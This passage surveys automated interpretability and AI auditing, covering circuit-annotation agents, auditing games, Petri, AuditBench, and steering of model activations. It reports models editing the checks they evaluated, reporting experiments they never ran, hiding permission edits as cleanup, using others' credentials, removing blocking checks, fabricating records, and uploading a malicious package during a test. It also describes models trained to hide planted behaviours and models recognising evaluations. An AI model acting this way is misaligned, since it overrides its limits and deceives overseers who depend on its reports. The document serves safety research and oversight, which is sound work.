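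An attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group those with similar roles into supernodes, such as "Texas". This can take a person one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to do this for 5 to 60 cents a graph. The model labels each feature, sorts the most influential ones into named groups, adds the others in batches, and then merges or drops groups.

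They compared GPT-5 mini's groups of features with human ones on 15 graphs from Google's Gemma-2-2B. A judge model read a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, then picked the one feature it thought belonged. It was right 81% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups when these were about the size of the human ones, 67% for the human groups and 22% for random groups. In a similar test with passages of text, human and machine groups both scored 82%. These scores depend on descriptions written by a language model, so they favour groups whose descriptions fit together, even if the groups play no part in Gemma's answer.

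Patel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the groups affect the model's answers. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made that answer more likely. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. It also ignores the edges of the graph and so discards much of what circuit tracing found.

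The low cost lets researchers search without a hypothesis. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, and another model chose ten for people to read. Two of those were interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence mentions no water, and Gemma's continuation named the Flathead River, which suggests that it had planned ahead. Patel and colleagues call interpretability "inherently dual-use" because it can benefit capabilities as well as safety.

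*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system from the group behind the neuron circuits, uses more of the graph. It records which input words raise each neuron and which outputs the neuron raises, then groups neurons that match on both. Language models then describe each group and test the descriptions by simulation, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. On eight groups from the Dallas task, the descriptions predicted effects on the output better than human labels did (an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65) and predicted the effects of input words about equally well (0.77 against 0.78). The comparison may be biased toward the models' descriptions, because the researchers sampled several per group and kept the one that scored best on the same measure.

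### Agents that run their own experiments

In these systems a researcher fixes the steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses its next experiment after seeing the results of the last. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, an agent that finds and explains individual features but doesn't trace whole circuits. Given a request such as "find features for Spanish", it compares feature activations on Spanish and other prompts and selects the features that differ clearly. It then proposes an explanation of a feature, writes prompts that should activate it and similar prompts that shouldn't, runs them, and revises the explanation.

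The researchers tested it on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2 models, using as a baseline a label that the same language model wrote in one attempt. A revised label ranked highest for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates don't show that revision helps, because each baseline label was compared with labels from up to four rounds of revision. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would rank highest about 80% of the time by chance.

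Individual cases are better evidence. The first label for one feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology, but the agent's experiments showed that informal French phrasing activated it. In a weight-sparse transformer, a model whose training forces most of its weights to zero, the agent found neurons that other researchers had identified through manual circuit analysis. In Gemma, it found a direction related to requests about explosives. When it steered against this direction, the model became less likely to refuse one such request but still refused an unrelated illicit one. The researchers withheld the feature's identity because a precise explanation of a safeguard can also help someone remove it.

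Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested agents on whole circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Their benchmark has 84 small models with 163 labelled components. The right answers are known because each model implements a short program, such as one that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The agent receives the circuit's location and some inputs and outputs. It must assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out the task of the whole circuit.

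Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role for a component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
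| Correct task for the whole circuit | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

No model was best at every stage. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed. The scores for roles should be compared with a baseline of 44%, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and an agent that always guessed it would be right that often. Testing hypotheses improved accuracy on the whole task, which fell from 75% to 65% for Claude and from 83% to 69% for Gemini when that stage was removed.

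The ranking changed on a real model. Khan and colleagues gave the three stronger models a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often mistook components whose activations correlated with the answer for causes of it. One circuit is a small sample, but the result shows that good scores on artificial models may not carry over to the models safety researchers care about.

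### Discovery or recall?

Khan and colleagues used artificial circuits partly because an agent may already know the published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed how serious this problem is in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, where they built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuit tasks from published papers. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the human ones. But the same model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one attempt.

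One task involved a well-known circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific components, by layer and number, and their functions. While working on the task, Claude had not mentioned recognising the circuit, and its explanations mostly avoided the paper's terminology, so a reader of its report would have had no reason to suspect that it was recalling the circuit.

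To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled share passed 70%, so it did use the experimental results. Its accuracy barely changed when the shuffled share was lower, perhaps because the true pattern was still visible or because Claude was filling the gaps from memory.

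The published answers can also be wrong. One paper described an attention head as attending to the previous word, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. They therefore proposed a test that doesn't rely on human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07 across five tasks. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the human experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. By this measure, the agent found some real structure, but less than the experts did.

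### Who checks the agents?

In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan said that agents could already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck was now reviewing and trusting them. Some agents reported ablation studies that did not appear in their code. In response, his group developed another agent, MechEvalAgent, which *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes in full.

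MechEvalAgent examines a project's code and data as well as its report. It assesses coherence by checking whether the plan, code and conclusions agree. It assesses reproducibility by running the code and repeating the experiments without seeing the original report, and a separate agent compares the results. It assesses generalizability by testing whether the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task.

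The researchers applied it to 30 projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, often for mundane reasons such as missing packages, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. In one project, an agent wrote that its results "strongly supports" its conclusion, although the circuit it had found kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent computed a score on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so.

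Human experts found 87 failures in the same projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them, plus 51 that the experts had missed. When the system did not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. Some of the 51 extra failures may not be real, because the system recorded a failure if any one of three runs reported it. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer.

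Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files they were checking to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted the agent's access to the files and tightened the instructions, which nearly solved the problem. Tan had conceded in his talk that nobody knew how to evaluate such an evaluator. A regulator who relied on one to approve exempted research would have the same difficulty.

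### The argument from automatic verification

Interpretability might be one of the first parts of safety research that AI systems can take over, because machines can check at least some of the work. The online essay *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues this in detail. It assumes AI systems as good as human experts and proposes training them on a reward that a computer can calculate.

One agent studies a target model and develops an interpretability method without seeing the test tasks. A second agent does those tasks twice, once with the method and once without. The reward depends on two differences:

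gain in performance = performance with the method − performance without it

saving in compute = compute without the method − compute with it

The tasks' answers must be hard to predict from the target's behaviour but easy to check. For instance, the agent might predict how well the target would perform with the best possible prompt. The author thinks that about 25 tasks could be enough, and forecasts with 66% confidence that AI systems will automate open-ended interpretability research between 2027 and 2030.

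The argument is strongest for narrow questions, such as whether ablating a component changes an answer. The author accepts that it doesn't extend to problems such as power-seeking, for which nobody can write down a metric in advance. Even a successful method may miss what matters most. For example, if a model pursued a goal over a period ten times longer than any input in the training tasks, nothing in the reward would train the method to represent that goal.

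Other tasks have a goal but no reliable way to score results. For example, finding inputs that make a target model behave badly requires deciding what counts as bad, and at scale a judge model would make that decision. The author warns that a method optimized hard enough for the judge's scores would learn the judge's biases instead of facts about the target.

An outcome score may also not show how an agent got its answer. In Khan and colleagues' study, Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, identified a circuit's task as often as HyVE, 77% of the time on 31 tasks. But it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. A reward based on that score would be the same for a correct guess as for a correct answer backed by causal evidence. Checking the process too would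 help, but that requires a system like MechEvalAgent, which has its own faults.

Even if the reward worked, it might not produce understanding, because methods could get excellent scores without explaining much of how a model works. The author gives a 40% chance that the methods would explain much of it, a 25% chance that they would be a collection of task-specific predictors that offer people no systematic insight, and a 15% chance that they would succeed without interpreting the model at all.

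The choice of tasks is a further problem for an exemption. The author says the tasks needn't have anything to do with safety, and one example is predicting which training examples would most reduce a model's loss. The prediction is easy to verify, but an AI system that made it well would also help a lab train a better model with less compute, which a ban on AI improving AI is supposed to prevent.

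## How do AI systems audit other models?

Researchers begin an audit without knowing whether the target model has a fault or what it might be, whereas circuit research starts from a behaviour somebody has already noticed, such as a model's answer to a question about Dallas. Anthropic noted that auditing by hand takes so much of researchers' time that people may not keep up with the number of new models, and that it is hard to know what an audit has missed. AI agents can help with both problems because researchers can run the same audit many times on models whose faults they planted.

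### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a new model tells people who say they are journalists that the Colosseum is in Milan, and its developer doesn't know. An auditing agent's most basic tool for discovering this is chat. It can write the target model's system prompt and send messages as a user over many turns. It may also be able to prefill the target's answer, which means writing the opening words and letting the target finish. If it has access to activations, it can list the features active at each word, steer the target or question an activation oracle. If it has access to the training data, it can search the documents by meaning.

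The agent begins with conversations on many subjects, posing as different users. When it poses as a journalist planning a trip, the target model gives the wrong city for a monument. This error could have many causes, so the agent asks the same question 20 times as a journalist and 20 times as a teacher, changing nothing else. If the answer is Milan 17 times for the journalist and never for the teacher, the profession affects the answer. The agent then tests how far the behaviour extends by asking about other monuments or mentioning the profession only in passing. It may also search the training data for documents that could have taught the pattern.

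The auditing agent's report describes the behaviour it found, what triggers it and how often it occurred, with transcripts as evidence. If the agent finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have created the situation that triggers the behaviour, for example by posing as a journalist.

### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to learn how often audits miss faults. One team trains a fault into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In a game published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have and conceal the goal of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training in ways the trainers didn't intend. Three of four human teams found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

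Each person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill. Anthropic therefore introduced three auditing agents in July 2025.

The investigator agent has chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. In one run, it used interpretability to hypothesise that the target recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this. It won the March 2025 game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise which attempt was right. The agent may do worse on other models, because Anthropic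 developed and tested it on the same game.

The evaluation agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without knowing what to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. One commenter on LessWrong objected that the agents had missed some of the most dangerous behaviours, namely deliberately poor research and hard-coded answers to software tests. Ten behaviours are too few to establish a pattern, but an average success rate can hide a weakness of this kind.

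### Petri

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source auditing agent. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model turns it into a long conversation with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools the target tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, this lets a researcher test many hypotheses with minutes of hands-on work. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the first tests, on 14 leading models, found deception and whistleblowing.

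A target model may recognise a simulated conversation as a test and behave differently from how it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the conversations more realistic. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, separated the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. Anthropic also transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). By then, Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

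Petri's scores are only a proxy for how a model behaves in the real world, as Anthropic acknowledged in a study of AI agents that retrain models to correct their faults.

### Which tools help an auditing agent?

An auditing game with one target model can't show which auditing tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

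The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some targets on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. They then trained the targets not to confess, using either examples of answers that kept the behaviour hidden or a stricter method that also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 targets.

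The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A judge model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right, which is lenient because wrong guesses were not penalized. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tool set, with 13 tool sets and more than 11,000 audits in all.

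| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. The helper model writes varied prompts for these tools, runs them all and gives the auditor the results. Without the helper, the three tools did no better than chat, partly because the auditor used them badly. The auditor never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

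Some tools made the agent's audits worse by distracting it. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's transcripts had a similar effect, because the agent relied on them and explored less on its own. But they helped it recognise targets that deferred to users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 audits compared with 17 using chat alone. Petri's average was low partly because its default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and were not designed to cover every kind of unwanted behaviour.

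### What does access to a model's internals add?

Five of the tools in AuditBench use activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they make likely. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The rate was about 34% with or without the tools on targets that had learned from conversations. The tools lowered the rate by almost four points on targets with the stricter training against confession. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

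One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits using chat alone. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoders, which revealed features for regulation and criticism of government and so gave it a subject to ask about. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with prefilling by a helper model, so better questioning worked at least as well as the interpretability tools.

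None of the activation-based tools helped the agent discover that one target model flattered Anthropic researchers. The tools mostly read activations from 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. User sampling, in which the target writes the user's messages, worked because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With a helper model, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

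An agent may not understand the clues that activations provide. One target hard-coded the answers to software tests, and its active features included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

Interpretability did better in other experiments. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the March 2025 game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave agents written descriptions of activations from the same kind of target. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the training data. Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor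 find hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original.

However, planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find this way. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, while faults that arise during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The comparison also requires an earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

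Access to a model's internals seems most useful for finding things that the model doesn't write down. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in a scenario in which an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Claude refused to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons and didn't mention that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context", which an auditor who could only chat with Claude would have missed. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions showed this recognition in more than 5% of cases in ten of 16 evaluations, while Claude's written reasoning seldom mentioned it in most of them. The descriptions make Claude's refusal weaker evidence that it wouldn't blackmail a real engineer, though they don't show that it would. Because such descriptions can be wrong, Fraser-Taliente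 and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

### Audits of frontier models in 2026

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview also found a difference between what the model wrote and what its activations suggested. An early version inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't allowed to make, then removed the code and described this as tidying up. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for concealment were active at the time, and that a tool that turns activations into text described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic said such behaviour was extremely rare, and the final version seems to behave better.

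OpenAI also has auditing agents, which change a task or its environment, watch how the target responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

Anthropic's largest investigation of the year began after four Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' task was to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. To look for other cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four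 known incidents and no others of similar severity.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed, but it later conceded that it should not have made such a strong claim.

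The conclusion changed mainly because of resampling, in which researchers run the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed its tool outputs to fresh copies of the model without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system.

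Anthropic diagnosed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its interpretability analyses only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Most of the evidence therefore came from the transcripts and from experiments that changed the model's input, neither of which required reading its activations.

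Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of its tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. The company has since recreated the situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

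The incidents also influenced what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. Its long-term aim had been to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is focusing on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

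Lindsey gave three reasons. First, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, real incidents have to be investigated, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Third, the team wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

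The Mythos 5 investigation supports the first of these concerns, since the model's written reasoning was plentiful and still misled Anthropic. But the interpretability evidence in that case was weak, so the new priorities are based more on what safety researchers need than on what the methods can already do reliably. The priorities also bring interpretability closer to model development, because explaining a fault's root cause may identify the part of training that produced it, while a list of feature descriptions is little help in training a model.

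### Who receives the diagnosis?

A successful audit produces a diagnosis that somebody can act on, and it sometimes identifies a likely cause. The developer usually receives the report first. OpenAI validates findings that expose gaps in its tests and turns them into fixed tests, which it uses to compare models and try out remedies. It also plans to make auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company changed its containment, monitoring and tests after the cyber incidents.

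Companies occasionally audit competitors' models too. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results. Otherwise, the public sees what a company chooses to release, such as system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check and extend its analysis.

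Outside evaluators see more, but they have to negotiate the terms of their access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For the cyber incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR much wider access for at least eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees allowed to share confidential information.

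Regulators could receive audit findings and have the power to act on them. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. Regulators could then block a model's release, or even its training, if the risks were unacceptable. Until such a law exists, the developers of the next model are best placed to act on a diagnosis. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found no single root cause, but found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, which is both a safety finding and advice on how to train a model.

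## Where does describing a model end and changing it begin?

When an audit ends in advice on training, it's hard to say where interpretability stops and model development starts. One rule could exempt descriptive work and leave interventional work under the ban. Descriptive work reports what is in a model. It includes labels for neurons and features, circuit diagrams, and probes that run as monitors, for instance to flag answers that a model's activations suggest are false. Interventional work changes a model's activations, weights or training. Its best-known tools are steering and weight editing.

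The division between describing a model and changing it is attractive because an inspector could apply it without predicting what the research will lead to, by checking that the project left the model unchanged. But interpretability researchers usually want to understand models in order to control them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that studying a model's internal mechanisms can bring both a richer understanding and more reliable control. They list steering and knowledge editing among the field's safety applications, alongside monitoring.

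### The arithmetic of a direction

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their activations at the word "Colosseum" are h = (3, 4). A researcher wants to find the layer's direction for ancient Rome. A simple method, difference in means, averages the activations over passages about ancient Rome and subtracts their average over other passages. If these averages are (5, 4) and (1, 4), the difference is (4, 0). Scaling it to length 1 gives the direction v = (1, 0).

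The strength of the feature at "Colosseum" is h·v = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, which a monitor could compare with a threshold. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations, and ablation subtracts the part of them that lies along v. An edit changes the stored model. Many layers add a fixed list of numbers, the bias b, to their output, so adding 2v to the bias has the same effect as steering by 2v on every word. If the (3, 4) was the sum of (2, 3) from the input and a bias of (1, 1), the new bias is (3, 1) and the output is (5, 4).

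| Operation | Formula | Result | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | h·v | 3 | Nothing |
| Steering | h + 2v | (5, 4) | Activations, while the model runs |
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | (0, 4) | Activations, while the model runs |
| Editing the bias | b + 2v in place of b | (5, 4) | The stored model |

In a real model, v has thousands of entries and few are zero, so steering moves many neurons at once, but the formulas stay the same. Once a researcher has v, going from reading to steering takes about one line of code. Most of the effort goes into finding v and working out what it represents, and both count as description.

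### Testing a description means changing the model

Descriptive work also needs interventions. A circuit diagram is a claim about causes, so researchers test it by intervening on the model, as in ACDC and HyVE. Without a sound test, an agent can mistake a correlation for a cause, as Gemini did with the addition circuit.

A researcher may label a feature "baseball" only because they looked at an unusual collection of text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore use steering to test labels. They matched sparse autoencoder features with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Then they clamped each feature, fixing its strength at a chosen value, and checked whether the model began to write about the topic. If clamping the "baseball" feature produces text about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the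 data.

In September 2024, Goodfire had Claude label the features of Llama 3 8B from examples of text that activated them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the method struggled with many of the most influential features. These often activate on punctuation or special tokens, so Claude described the tokens and missed the information that the model stores there. Goodfire suggested that an interpreter could do better by ablating or increasing a feature and watching the effect. A strict ban on intervention would therefore make the exempted descriptions less reliable as safety evidence, which would make the exemption hard to defend.

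### Experiments and products

The natural reply is that temporarily altering a model in an experiment differs from making a lasting change and shipping the result as a product. Ablating the ancient Rome direction for a hundred prompts usually makes the target model worse, nobody relies on its answers, and the model is back to normal when the experiment ends. This reply is right but incomplete, and a rule based on it would allow most of the circuit and labelling work described so far.

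One difficulty is that steering is temporary in products too. A company can add 2v every time its model runs without changing the weights, so the rule would have to depend on who uses the output. Covering only products would also be too narrow, since the feedback loop that worries supporters of a ban runs inside laboratories. A steered model that only writes code for its developer's own researchers is not a product, but it could still speed up work on the next model.

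A temporary intervention can also have lasting effects, as work on persona vectors shows. These are directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The software compares the average activations for responses that show the trait with those for responses that don't, as in the ancient Rome example. A developer can then subtract the vector while the model runs, or use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it. The steering ends before anyone uses the model, but the weights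 differ from what they would have been without it.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured the effects on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on data full of sycophancy or hallucination raised those traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy ended at 28–76%, depending on the model, and hallucination at 70–95%. General ability hardly changed as steering got stronger. For a given model and trait, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points. Each measurement comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

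The same experiments also had an effect that the exam could not detect. Steering against hallucination made all three models refuse far more harmful requests, while steering against sycophancy had small and inconsistent effects on refusals. Under a rule based only on tests of general ability, all of these models would count as unchanged.

Steering with persona vectors at run time is less predictable. Tang and colleagues found that the text stayed coherent in most cases, but coherence fell to 40% in one model at the highest steering strength. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that setting the strength separately for each input preserved or slightly improved MMLU scores. But the method set strengths near zero on those questions, so the result mostly shows that a model keeps its abilities when steering is very weak.

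The same vectors can also be used only to describe a model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses them to map which traits training has cultivated in open models, and argues that the vectors are better understood as a map than as a set of sliders. Under the proposed division, extracting a vector for that map would be exempt, but using the same vector to adjust a model's traits would not.

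### From a label to a control

If researchers publish a label together with its direction, a reader with a copy of the model has most of what they need to steer it, and can find a suitable strength by trying several values. In 2024, Goodfire released a tool that let users strengthen or weaken features that Claude had labelled, from a chat window. Before the release, the company filtered out many harmful features and offered them to safety researchers on request. It has since withdrawn the tool.

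Having a direction doesn't guarantee that steering with it works well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The task was to make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), which the researchers combined into one score:

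score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The researchers also measured how well each method detected which passages contained the concept. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

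| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is the best evidence for the proposed division. It detected concepts about as well as any method in the test but was nearly useless for steering, so a method that monitors a model well may still control it poorly. Prompting steered better than every method that worked on activations, and the sparse autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. For every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

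Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written feature labels, and they thought the autoencoders scored low partly because these labels were shallow, often describing single words. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly objects that many of the concepts are too fine-grained. Two studies have since narrowed the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) kept only features with a clear effect on the model's output, which raised the autoencoders' steering scores nearly threefold. Jørgensen and Hansen used better labels and chose a strength for each feature, and came close to LoRA but not to prompting.

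These improvements make the probe's result weaker evidence for a division between describing a model and changing it. The features that steer well are the ones whose labels match what they do to the output, and anyone trying to describe the model carefully would also want to find them. As descriptions improve, they therefore become more useful for controlling the model.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further by copying the way a prompt works. They compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction changes the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their method sets the amount token by token:

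steered h = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The expression w·h + b is a probe. In the two-neuron example, let w = (1, 0), b = −2 and α = 2. At "Colosseum", where h = (3, 4), the probe gives 1 and the steered activations are (5, 4). At "banana", where h might be (0, 4), the probe gives −2, which the max turns into zero, so the activations don't change. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. The method also combines monitoring and steering in a single formula.

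*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results from a broader test of 23 methods on 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals. No activation-steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage overall. On the larger of the two models tested, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the 0 to 2 scale, but lowered average performance on the other measures by 0.12 on a normalised scale. However, a developer can adjust the strength of steering continuously, which a written instruction doesn't allow.

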